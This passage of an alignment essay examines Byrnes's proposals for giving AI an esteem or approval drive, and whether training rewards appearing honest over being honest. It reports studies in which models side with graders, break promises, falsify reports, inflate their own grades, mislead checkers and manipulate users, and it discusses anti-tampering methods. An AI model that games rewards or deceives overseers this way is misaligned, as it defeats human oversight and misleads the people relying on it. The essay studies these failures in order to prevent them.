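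The pessimist's other argument is about honesty, with Byrnes himself as the example. Byrnes thinks he is more honest than average. When he feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and imagines his shame. The pessimist says this picture comes to mind only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. He argues that a superintelligence could devise lies so hard to detect that the idea of getting caught would be incoherent, like "a static spinning spherical octagon", and then nothing would stop it from lying. In his view, Approval Reward produces some cooperation among people of comparable power, because they can catch and shame each other, but it can't be expected to make a superintelligence treat humans well.

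The optimist answers that Byrnes's fear of getting caught lying has surprisingly little to do with other people's displeasure. Byrnes worries about getting caught even when the person he lied to wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him, even if he knows they will think less of him. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and dreads failing at this in private as well as in public.

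The pessimist objects that pride may need occasional contact with real approval and disapproval to keep working properly. People sometimes start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated, or when nobody can check their power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as someone who stayed fairly sane and humble while holding a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years. Not everyone would accept the example, because Lee's government detained some of its opponents for years without trial. As the optimist admits, Lee also never had absolute power, whereas a superintelligence might.

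If people do need this contact, the optimist hopes designers could find and adjust the mechanism responsible. The pessimist doubts it. If an AI keeps learning from people's reactions, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which those reactions no longer indicate what the designers meant to teach. If it stops learning from them, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both possibilities intuitively unacceptable but thinks we may have to live with one of them.

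The optimist's evidence is mostly one man's observations of his own mind, and Byrnes warns that he may not be typical. It still shows that fear of exposure and concern for honesty can feel alike but be different motives. These motives would lead a powerful AI to behave very differently. Byrnes points out that a ruthless AI that was only cautious about getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan. In the worked example, an AI with nine admirers and a drive for real admiration would be honest when its chance of being caught was 5%, but would start lying when the chance fell to 1%. Someone who had watched it only when the chance was 5% might reasonably have concluded that it was honest.

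Byrnes doesn't think a wish for approval is enough to keep a far more powerful AI honest. The AI would have to take pride in being honest rather than in appearing honest.

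## Which version training on approval is likely to produce

Whether an AI comes to care about being honest or about appearing honest depends on its training. Suppose designers reward the lecturing AI whenever people approve of its talks. Several drives would fit the record of approval equally well, but training doesn't select among them at random. Some may be easier to learn or may arise sooner.

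### Why appearing good is easier to learn

Applause comes within seconds of the end of a talk. A listener's considered opinion may take a week to form, and the AI may find out about it only if she comes back or sends a friend. In reinforcement learning, the longer the delay before a reward, the harder it is to identify which of the AI's earlier computations deserve credit for it. A routine that anticipates applause therefore gets quicker and clearer feedback than one that anticipates what people will think next week.

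Applause also predicts the reward better, because the microphone measures nothing else. The AI may not learn much from accidental differences between applause and opinion, but some differences will depend on what the AI does. Suppose it happens to end one talk by asking everyone to give the organisers a big hand. The microphone picks up the clapping for the organisers just as it would clapping for the AI, so the AI gets a high reward, and training makes it more likely to end that way again. Training likewise reinforces any other way the AI finds to seem better received than it is.

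In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes makes a related argument about honesty. He imagines designers making an AI that finds the approval of one man, Hugh, rewarding. The designers can choose whose approval matters, but they have little control over which of Hugh's preferences the AI learns to satisfy. Hugh may value honesty a great deal, but he expressed approval every time he approved of the AI, and only some of those occasions involved honesty. Byrnes thinks the AI would end up with something like a conventional status drive, "happy to lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval."

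He also thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty. An AI learning to predict Hugh needs to track how it comes across, because that affects what he does next. Whether it told him the truth often makes no difference to his reaction.

Byrnes's argument gives us more reason to expect an attitude-based drive than an earned-esteem drive, but it doesn't show that the AI would be satisfied with words of approval alone. Hugh's words are signals, whereas to come across as honest to him, the AI has to make him believe that it is honest. If it forced him at gunpoint to call it honest, it would have the words but would not have come across well. So an AI that learned to come across well would have an attitude-based drive, because it would want Hugh to think well of it and wouldn't care how he came to do so.

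The same is true of the data that developers use to train language models on people's preferences. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who answered similar requests for advice. The models validated the user's feelings in 72% of their answers, compared with 22% for the people. The researchers also took accounts of quarrels from a Reddit forum and had a model rewrite each one from the other party's side. In 48% of cases, the language models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that datasets of human preferences reward this kind of flattery.

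A developer who trains on such data will therefore reward a model for pleasing people when it should have corrected them. But the people who preferred a flattering answer probably did think it was better, so training on their choices rewards the model for winning real but undeserved esteem, rather than for producing signs of esteem that nobody feels.

### How real regard might win instead

Turner's argument that reward need not become an agent's goal seems to offer some hope. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so must produce agents that want it. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training also selects for reaching red things.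 He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it.

Turner expects an agent to start caring about something that has accompanied reward before it forms any goal about reward. An agent that cared about putting trash away would then avoid pressing its reward button, because doing so would train it to care about the button instead of the trash.

This is a reason to doubt that the lecturing AI would care about the number its microphone sends to the reward function, but not a reason to think it would care about opinions, because applause has accompanied reward more closely than opinions have. In a 2023 note, Turner also restricted the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. A brain-like AGI would plan with such a model.

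A more direct hope is that the AI will come to value real regard before it can fake the signals. While it is still a beginner, it can't frighten an audience or invent one, so it has to impress people by giving good talks. Designers could stop adjusting its motives at that stage to try to preserve good ones. Byrnes calls this "under-sculpting" and doubts that it would work, because he expects the AI to learn to make a good impression before it learns to be sincerely good. Turner similarly advises keeping reward buttons out of an AI's reach until it can foresee what pressing them would do to it.

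Both proposals depend on the AI having acquired the right desire by then. An AI that has never been able to fake applause has had no need to distinguish applause from good opinion. If its designers stop the training early, they will preserve whatever desire it has learned, and they may not know what that is.

Byrnes has described a better outcome in people. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of someone whose idols celebrate honesty and who comes to take pride in being honest. She wants more than their approval, since she would be ashamed of a lie they never heard about. But by the time he wrote the *Notes*, Byrnes thought an AI was more likely to develop such pride from its own interests than from anyone's approval.

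Language models may learn in a different order from beginners and children, because they train on an enormous amount of writing about what people think of one another before anyone rewards them. They therefore already have the idea of a listener's good opinion at the first reward, and don't have to build it from experience with clapping. This weakens the argument that training favours signals because they are simpler. However, the same writing is full of examinations, product ratings and confidence tricks, so the idea of pursuing the signs of approval may be available just as early. Turner says he has not tried to analyse how this earlier training would affect his argument.

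Training might also produce a desire for real regard because real regard is what different signals have in common. Suppose the AI is rewarded through clapping in one hall, star ratings in another and repeat bookings in a third. A desire for clapping would help in only one of them. Choosing talks by picturing what the audience will think would work in all three, so every reward would strengthen that method. The AI might then use it in a fourth hall, where people show their opinion in a way it has never encountered.

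This is probably the best reason to expect a drive aimed at minds, but it also supports the less welcome possibility that the AI could learn to work out what earns the reward in each hall and then do that. This method would also work in all three halls, and it requires no interest in anyone's opinion. Some language models seem to have learned something like it.

### Models that side with the grader

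Developers train many language models on programming tasks that an automatic grader scores, for example by running tests on the code. A good score usually means the model has done what the user wanted, so its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it was aiming for the score or for the user's goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed.

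They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbooks about a harmless matter of programming style. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards compact expressions called list comprehensions, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy uses comprehensions in a share *R*₁ of its answers and the second in a share *R*₂, then

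gap = *R*₁ − *R*₂

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the users. The design needs two opposed parties because models in early trials with only one tended to infer that everyone else shared that party's taste.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, all from before any safety training. On average across 14 kinds of programming task, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when two of those three conflicted with each other. The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

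They then replaced programming style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the model had learned | Early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
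| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late model was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it learned from the documents, so its dishonesty didn't come from believing that the grader wanted results. It behaved far better when it believed the grader wanted honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. These results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the public never used these versions of o3.

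The study is suggestive about esteem because the late model usually broke its promise when it thought the grader would approve, even though a supervisor would presumably think less of it for doing so. But the grader is a program with no opinion of the model apart from the score, so the model never had to choose between a high score and the grader's good opinion. The model may also not have wanted the supervisor's good opinion, in which case it gave up nothing it wanted by breaking the promise.

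The o3 models also follow much cruder hints about scoring. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, a user asks for a random odd number while stray data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model answers 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports variations on this conflict. The late model followed the hint when its label was "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so it was evidently aiming for a good score and not just copying whatever the stray data mentioned. It could also decode a hint written in an obscure programming language that is notoriously hard to read.

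In a variation that comes closer to setting a score against a person's opinion, the researchers warned the model that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. The model still sometimes followed the hint. That would be good evidence that it valued the score more than the reviewer's regard if it had expected the reviewer to disapprove, but it often convinced itself that the warning was a bluff.

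The version of o3 that OpenAI released followed the hint less often, so later training seems to have removed the tendency or covered it up. Discussing the results, one of the researchers declined to call the late model a simple reward seeker and wrote that "we can't tell what it is." A model might want a high score for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between these motives either.

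Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes another motive that could look like a drive for esteem but isn't one. A model with this motive wants developers to select it for use, even if that means giving up some reward. Similarly, the lecturing AI might want above all to be invited back, and care about applause and good opinion only because both help. Training on approval would strengthen this motive too.

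### Models that mark their own work

In other experiments, models could raise their reward without anybody judging them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models into four training games with hidden loopholes, including one that involved tampering with the reward and another that involved self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Sometimes their performance on the ordinary task also stayed the same or improved, so good performance doesn't rule out exploitation.

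In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) isolated the effect of letting a model set its own reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the reward was an outside score for accuracy. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was used as the reward.

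They begin with a short proof that an agent maximising its reward would always give itself full marks. Suppose honest work earns at most *r* on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent can always grade itself 1 instead. If it does one honest task first and grades itself 1 from then on, it loses at least 1 − *r* compared with grading itself 1 from the start. If honest work earns 0.2, the loss is at least 0.8, and no later reward can make up for it because the agent could have had that reward anyway.

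For summaries, the results were much as the proof predicts. When its own grades set the reward, Llama came to grade its summaries at about 0.95, though they scored about 0.05. When outside scoring set the reward, they scored about 0.20. But some of the inflation had nothing to do with reward. The average gap between grade and score was about 0.92 when the grades counted and about 0.55 when they didn't, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of that 0.92. The outside score can also undervalue a good summary, because it measured how far the wording overlapped with a reference summary. On the film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20 even when the grades counted. In arithmetic, Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 while inflating its grades.

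The models could have behaved this way without wanting reward, so the result doesn't refute Turner, even though Africa and Ting used one of the training methods his post is about. Whenever a model happened to write a high grade, it received a high reward, and training made high grades more likely. This could have produced a habit of writing high numbers, just as the trash-collecting agent has habits of recognising trash and picking it up. To show that the models wanted reward, someone would have to move the reward to a different action and see whether the models pursued it there before further training taught them to.

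This experiment didn't involve anyone's admiration either. The third condition only slightly resembles a belief-based drive. The model acts as its own admiring audience, but it can write "1.0" without believing that its summary is good. The experiment does show that if a model can produce the signal directly during training, training will strengthen that behavior.

### Models that win over their judges

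Researchers have known for years that training on approval can reward deception. In a 2017 example cited by Africa and Ting, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Two studies from 2024 found deceptive behaviour in language models. In one, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human judgement, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers to questions about long texts and about 18 points more likely to accept wrong answers to programming problems.

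In the same year, Williams and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with the others, even when only about 2% of users were vulnerable.

Neither study is evidence of a signal-based drive. A checker who accepts a wrong answer believes it is right and thinks better of the model for it, like the audience for the stolen proof. A model that wanted only a high rating might have misled her, but so might one that wanted her good opinion and didn't care whether it deserved it. The users in Williams's study were simulated, but their ratings and attitudes still changed together.

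These results are old, and the models in them were much weaker than today's. Researchers have since moved from showing that training on approval can produce deception towards asking what the resulting models aim for. The work on o3 is an example of this later research, though it used an automatic grader instead of human approval.

The experiments suggest that the shortcut available during training may matter a great deal. A model that could get a high score only by satisfying a human judge learned to do so, honestly or not, while a model that could write the score itself did that. If an AI acquires an esteem drive at all, the first setting seems more likely to produce an attitude-based drive, and the second a drive aimed at signals. Neither setting gives the AI much reason to prefer informed admiration to mistaken admiration, so an earned-esteem drive looks least likely to arise from approval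 alone. This is an inference from experiments that were not about esteem.

### What a better experiment would need

None of these models is known to want admiration. The closest test so far may be in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to win as much as possible in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it learned to exploit a cooperative partner. They then gave it several tests of social preference, including a narcissism questionnaire that covers the wish for admiration. The model had become more selfish and individualistic overall, but that isn't the same as wanting admiration. And a model that describes itself as craving admiration may only be playing a character who does.

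The models also have nothing known to work like the human reward circuit that Byrnes proposes, in which the thought of a pleased person can itself produce a reward. In these experiments, the reward depended on what the model wrote. *How's it going?* (2026) offers a distant parallel, reporting that small reward signals can change a language model's behaviour broadly by recruiting existing representations that resemble those of faring well or badly. It does not claim that the model feels anything. Even if such a representation functioned like a feeling, Byrnes's circuit would need it to respond to what other people seem to feel about the model, and nobody has shown that it does.

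A better experiment would begin by trying to create an esteem drive. Researchers could train two models to give the same short talks, rewarding one for listeners' honest ratings and the other for accuracy. After training, they would check whether the first model had developed the drive. For instance, they could offer both models a choice between points in a game and a stranger's good opinion, and see whether the first gave up more points.

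Next, they could use the o3 study's method to separate the effects on ratings from the effects on opinions. They would train two copies of the first model on fictional documents about audiences. One copy would learn that jokes raise a talk's ratings without changing people's private opinion of the speaker, and that worked examples improve that opinion without changing the ratings. The other copy would learn the same thing with jokes and worked examples swapped.

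| | First copy | Second copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes that jokes raise | Ratings | Private opinion |
| Believes that worked examples raise | Private opinion | Ratings |
| If it wants ratings, it will use more | Jokes | Worked examples |
| If it wants good opinions, it will use more | Worked examples | Jokes |

Suppose 70% of the first copy's talks contained jokes and 20% of the second copy's did. The model would be following ratings over opinions by 50 percentage points. If the figures were reversed, it would be following opinions. A general tendency to include jokes would raise both figures and largely cancel out in the comparison.

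The documents should also rule out some practical motives. They could tell both copies that the AI will see the ratings but its developers never will, and that the listeners will never meet the AI again or talk about it to anyone. A model that wanted high ratings only to get through training, or to be selected for use, would then have little reason to seek them. The accuracy-trained model should take the same test, because any preference it shared with the first model probably didn't come from training on approval.

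To test for the other drives, the researchers would have to give the model further choices. A belief-based drive could look like an attitude-based one here, since a model that knows ratings are no evidence of good opinion would have little reason to believe it was admired because of them. The researchers could offer the model a filter that would hide bad reviews and make it forget the filter existed. A model driven to believe it was admired would have a reason to accept. To look for an earned-esteem drive, they could teach the copies that listeners admire speakers who exaggerate their achievements, and see whether the copies began to exaggerate.

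This design avoids one difficulty with training on opinions, because the private opinions never affect the reward and so can't become another signal for the model to learn. But a model may recognise the situation as a test and do what it thinks the researchers hope to see. It may also doubt that people give high ratings to speakers they don't admire, in which case both copies would behave much the same and the result would mean little.

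If the method worked, the researchers could repeat it with models that had different shortcuts in training. One could learn from raters it couldn't fool, another from raters it could mislead, and a third from a rating form it could fill in itself. If only the third model pursued high ratings over the raters' good opinion, designers would have a practical reason to keep an AI from entering or changing its own ratings while training shapes its goals.

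## Proposals for tying the drive to real judgement

An AI that cannot write its own ratings can still get high ones by fooling the people who give them. Several proposals would tie an esteem drive to what people really think, or to what they would think if they knew the facts. Most are only theoretical, and nobody is known to have used one to build an AI with an esteem drive.

### Rewarding the AI's idea of someone's opinion

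Because a microphone can measure only applause, designers might do better to look inside the AI for its belief about how a listener feels towards it, and reward the AI when it believes the listener is pleased. Byrnes thinks the human reward works in roughly this way. An AI that played itself a recording of applause would know that nobody was pleased with it, so it would get no reward.

The designers would first have to know which part of the AI's learned model represents a person's feelings. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes three ways to find out. Designers could copy biology by giving the AI emotions of its own, and a circuit like the one he proposes for the brain could then pick out the AI's concepts of those emotions. They could let the AI watch videos of people until it learned to predict how they feel, then search its network for the resulting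 concepts and label them by hand. Or they could write that part of the model themselves.

Byrnes suspects that writing it by hand makes little sense. Listing the emotions is easy, but the AI also has to connect each one with faces, tones of voice and situations, which it can only do by learning. He leans towards searching the network. All three approaches would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotions and moods, which nobody has.

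A careful search for the AI's concept of admiration could still find the wrong concept. Byrnes raised this worry about his earlier proposal, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, which involved finding the AI's concept of human flourishing. He asked how anyone would know that they had found flourishing and not "person saying the words 'human flourishing'". Designers looking for admiration might similarly label the concept of a listener *saying* that she is impressed. They could check by describing two people to the AI, a frightened courtier who praises the king and a secret admirer who keeps quiet. The labelled concept should respond to the admirer if it is admiration and to the courtier if it is praise.

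Byrnes expects that the AI would have to deal with live people as well as videos, because the people in videos have feelings about one another but not about the AI. A live person might set it a problem and say "great!" when it solved it. Software that recognised particular people would let the designers choose whose approval counted, which he points out parents of teenagers can't do.

The AI would also need a way to tell when it was thinking about a person. Byrnes would use detectors for human faces and voices, but these can respond to things without minds. He speculates that people in the ancient Near East generally experienced realistic images as alive, and that this is why they fed and dressed their idols. Simulated listeners with convincing faces might set off an AI's detectors in the same way.

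Although this reward would depend on the AI's beliefs, the AI might come to want people's actual good opinion, like the employee who wants Zoe to be impressed with her. With this attitude-based drive, it would see no value in threats, fake applause or self-delusion. But it could still lie to a critic or rewire her, because she would then really think well of it.

### Keeping the labels right as the AI learns

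Even a correct label might not stay correct, a problem Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A visceral reaction is the AI's immediate sense that a thought is good or bad, and some outside source of right answers has to train it. For the lecturing AI, that source might be interviews in which listeners say what they thought of a talk. The designers can keep correcting the AI's reactions with new interviews indefinitely, or stop at some point.

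If the interviews continue, they become subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to push it up. Sooner or later a new technology will separate what listeners say from what they think. If someone invented an earpiece that made its wearers praise everything, the AI would wrongly learn from the next round of interviews that people wearing earpieces admire it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that an AI whose desires fit its rewards too closely will exploit every error in those rewards, and may force people to give good feedback if that feedback is part of the reward.

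If the designers stop updating the label, it stays attached to the same pattern while the AI's understanding changes. If the AI came to model admiration as several separate attitudes, the old concept could fall out of use or come to represent only warmth. Goslings also stop updating their idea of a mother within a day of hatching, but they don't later revise their understanding of what mothers are, as an AI might with admiration.

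Byrnes says he kept rejecting plans because of one half of the dilemma, then rejecting their replacements because of the other. He now regards both as unavoidable problems that people would face even if AGI were impossible. If designers have to choose, he thinks they should mostly keep correcting, as human societies do. They could delay some of the trouble by having the AI think about new technologies before anyone builds them, though he grants that hard thinking about philosophy could also upset its concepts.

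He also no longer thinks that stopping the corrections tends to make an AI less ruthless. He now thinks that stopping them on its own produces things like phobias and caution, and that niceness depends on pointing the reward at the right thing.

Continuing to correct an esteem drive would mean that people's reactions still partly shaped what the AI wanted. The AI would then have a motive to control those reactions, especially if it could foresee that honest ones would change its goals.

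### Ratings that the AI's actions cannot inflate

Another approach keeps ratings as the source of reward but tries to remove the incentive to tamper with them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes one method.

Suppose an AI can either give an honest talk, which its rater would score at 0.6, or hack the rating form so that every score reads 1. The rater would score the hack at 0 if the form still worked. Ordinary training gives the AI 0.6 for the talk and 1 for the hack, so it learns to hack. Under decoupled approval, the AI picks two options independently. It carries out one and asks the rater about the other, and the score counts only towards the option it asked about. If it hacks the form in a share *p* of its trials, the average scores are

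honest talk: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.6

hack: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0

When *p* is 0.5, the talk averages 0.8 and the hack 0.5. A hacked form gives both options a score of 1, which narrows the gap between them, but the talk still averages 0.6 × (1 − *p*) more, so training moves the AI away from hacking. If a hack permanently damaged the form, every score would be 1 and the AI would learn nothing more, but training still wouldn't push the AI towards hacking. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where an agent could push the objects that carried its feedback. Standard learners tampered with these objects, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the task.

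The calculation assumes that tampering gives every option the same score. If an AI rewired its rater to love being rewired, rewiring would score higher than an honest talk. The method also assumes that the rater understands what she is rating. If she doesn't know that a proof is stolen, she will approve of presenting it. Decoupled approval can protect the ratings from interference, but it doesn't stop the AI from deceiving the rater. It also doesn't settle whether the trained AI wants the ratings or the opinions behind them.

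A more recent method addresses tricks that take several steps. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained agents on an overseer's judgement of how promising each step looked, and didn't reward a step for what it led to later. In one test, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera with a box so that it could push extra boxes into a hole unseen. The agent trained with MONA didn't learn this, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward. But flattery takes only one step, so an overseer who enjoyed it would still reward it.

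### An informed judge whom nobody has manipulated

Real raters get tired, miss things and like compliments. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed instead guiding an AI by what a person *would* think under much better conditions. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI called Arthur, guided by the ratings his overseer, Hugh, would give if he had powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time to think. Arthur may make billions of small decisions a second, but each can reflect what Hugh would have said after thinking about it in depth.

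An AI that cared about this judge's opinion would have something close to Smith's desire for praiseworthiness, since no real person needs to hold the opinion. The judge would know who wrote the stolen proof. The judge's opinion wouldn't change if the AI threatened or rewired a real critic, or filled a hall with simulated listeners. If the AI predicted the judge correctly, and the judge had good values, this drive would rule out every bad strategy considered so far.

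The judge is hard to describe. Someone has to decide what Hugh hears and in what order, because a list of true facts can still mislead. Arbital suggests that Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, or help him judge in real time. The AI would then be briefing the judge whose approval it wanted, and it could present itself too favourably without lying, by choosing which facts to give and in what order.

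Defining manipulation of the judge is even harder. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that people's goals are partly undetermined and open to influence. He finds it very hard to draw a principled line between good ways of changing those goals, such as giving counsel or sharing ideas, and brainwashing. Suppose an AI gives a sceptical critic ten accurate books, she reads them willingly, and she ends up admiring the AI. Whether it manipulated her may depend on why it chose those ten, what it left out, and whether she would have minded if she had known.

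If the AI decides what counts as manipulation, it has a conflict of interest. If the critic decides afterwards, she will approve of any manipulation that worked on her. If she decides beforehand, she may rule out an argument that ought to have changed her mind.

Designers could avoid some of this by freezing the judge's standards before the AI starts talking to anyone. That would stop the AI from corrupting the standards, but it would also stop anyone from improving them. A judge with standards from 1750, for example, might admire an AI for defending slavery. Byrnes describes a similar "value drift dilemma" about an AI's own values. Unless we lock some of them in, we can't predict what the AI will want after great changes in technology and understanding, but locking them in prevents moral growth and makes the AI brittle.

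A rougher test might be more practical. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have. The constitution suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch an AI that had secretly chosen the ten books to flatter itself, but not one that openly taught a generation to value fast calculation above kindness, or one that felt no discomfort about anything it did.

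### Approving of acts instead of outcomes

An AI that is considering rewiring a critic to adore it could be guided by what she thinks of the plan now, which would appal her, rather than by what she will think of the AI afterwards. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes tries to keep this idea from Christiano's work without the training methods that came with it, which he doubts would work very well.

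He takes the reasoning from Demski. Just as an agent can judge changes to its goals by its current goals, an approval-directed agent rates a plan to change someone's mind by what she thinks of the plan before the change. In the worked example, rewiring gave the best chance of real admiration, at 0.98. If the AI instead chose whichever plan the critic would most approve of in advance, rewiring would rank at the bottom with threats and lies. The AI could see this with only a crude understanding of her, enough to know that people object to surgery without consent.

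The drive would still allow flattery, because many people approve of it while it is happening. But the drive is closer to earned esteem than a simple wish for admiration is, as long as the critic understands the plans she is judging.

In practice, no human could judge every plan the AI considers. Byrnes estimates that a person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. The AI would therefore need a learned imitation of its judge, and the imitation would make mistakes. If it wrongly approved one bad plan in 10,000, about a hundred out of a million bad plans would pass. An AI that searched for the plan with the highest score could easily choose one of those.

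The imitation would also be limited to what the judge knows. In Byrnes's example, an AI working on nanotechnology might think about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", and an imitation of its current supervisor could not give a useful response. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated supervisor could follow, arguing that a genuine new concept must have grown out of older ones. That might help, but it would also reward wrong explanations if they were clear and convincing.

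Byrnes acknowledges that he has solved neither problem. He argues only that something like act-based approval already exists in people. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and is confident that he could trick Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being disgusted by it, so the plan feels bad. Byrnes grants that Alex might go ahead anyway with strong enough reasons. Alex may also be mistaken about Hugh, who could be a liar himself.

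The judge could be fictional, like the cartoon character whose respect people try to deserve. A commenter objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is really good, nothing will correct it. The objection is serious, because an AI that couldn't brainwash a fictional hero could still reinterpret him. In many wars, Christians on both sides have imagined that Jesus approved of their cause. A fixed set of stories would limit how far the hero's opinions could move, but the stories might not cover questions such as brain implants.

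The same commenter couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the approval of fictional or historical characters. People in those fields seemed mostly to want the approval of living people. Byrnes replied that what people mainly do matters little for his purpose. Some people sometimes keep to a principle even when they are confident that those they care about most will despise them for it, and if brains can do that at all, he can try to find out how. Another commenter worried that an AI might choose the wrong judges and seek the approval of other copies of itself, whose values could drift from ours.

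### Pride and where it comes from

Alex's reluctance to trick Hugh is a form of pride. He no longer wants only Hugh's approval, but also to be the kind of person who deserves it. This is the desire for praiseworthiness again, but here it grows out of approval.

Some psychologists think pride exists to predict approval. In a university news report by Estrada, Daniel Sznycer describes it as "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that make others value them. His co-author Leda Cosmides adds that this wouldn't work well if people discovered only afterwards what brought approval. If they are right, that would explain why pride can restrain someone before anybody has reacted. But pride of this kind depends on what the audience values, so people whose neighbours admire cruelty can be proud of being cruel.

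In the *Notes*, Byrnes distinguishes two ways of coming to take pride in something. On the "person-first" route, Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur because his friends and favourite celebrities love wine. An AI that followed this route from a supervisor's approval would probably learn to make a good impression, as Byrnes argues about Hugh. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine before anyone's opinion influences him. He finds it exciting when other people talk about wine, and this excitement leads him to admire them. When he thinks of himself as a connoisseur, he imagines how these people would see him and feels proud.

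Byrnes suspects that another mechanism, which he calls "cross-talk" between different thoughts, leads to the same result. People often enjoy talking about an interest with someone who doesn't care about it, as if their own enthusiasm affected their impression of the listener's. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people share our tastes. If that were right, a very intelligent AI would soon correct the mistake and lose the pleasure. He now leans towards thinking that no false belief is involved, in which case the effect could last. He calls the details uncertain and very important.

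Byrnes would start by giving an AI a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. Any capable agent will try to avoid confusion because it gets in the way of its plans, so this alone doesn't make anyone safer. But Byrnes thinks that in people like him, the feeling has grown into a scrupulous pride in telling others the truth. He would like to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that would tell people things they didn't want to hear. He thinks pride in being helpful wouldn't be enough, because most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep pressing someone who is wrong.

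An AI that was proud of its honesty would have a reason not to steal a proof, and if it also cared about the truth for its own sake, it would have a reason not to edit its memory. But an honest AI could still make threats it meant to carry out, or tell a critic exactly how it planned to rewire her brain. To prevent this, its pride would have to include respect for other people's judgement, and it is less clear how a love of understanding would lead to that.

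Byrnes himself says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the others seem worse. He also admits that it would copy part of his temperament, which may be one reason he likes it. He imagines a pessimist who finds it terrifying to rely on such a convoluted arrangement in an AI with unprecedented power, and an optimist who hopes that the human example is a special case of some simpler idea that nobody has found yet.

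It is also unclear whether pride would last without real people to answer to. Byrnes's pessimist bases this doubt on the updating dilemma. If real people keep correcting the AI's sense of what deserves approval, the AI has a reason to influence what they express, and if nobody does, that sense may lose its meaning. Byrnes would keep real people involved anyway, because the AI is supposed to share its insights with them and because he thinks wanting their approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones.

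An AI with both pride and an ordinary wish to be admired could follow every social norm while the norms shifted, a little each year, towards admiring whatever it found easiest to do. Byrnes's pessimist fears that a desire about outcomes would win in this way over something as "squishy" as virtue. The optimist replies that the AI's virtuous side could also notice the pattern and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a superintelligence could look ahead. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but that designers would have to balance the motives correctly, and he doesn't know what settings would do that.

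### Leaving the drive out

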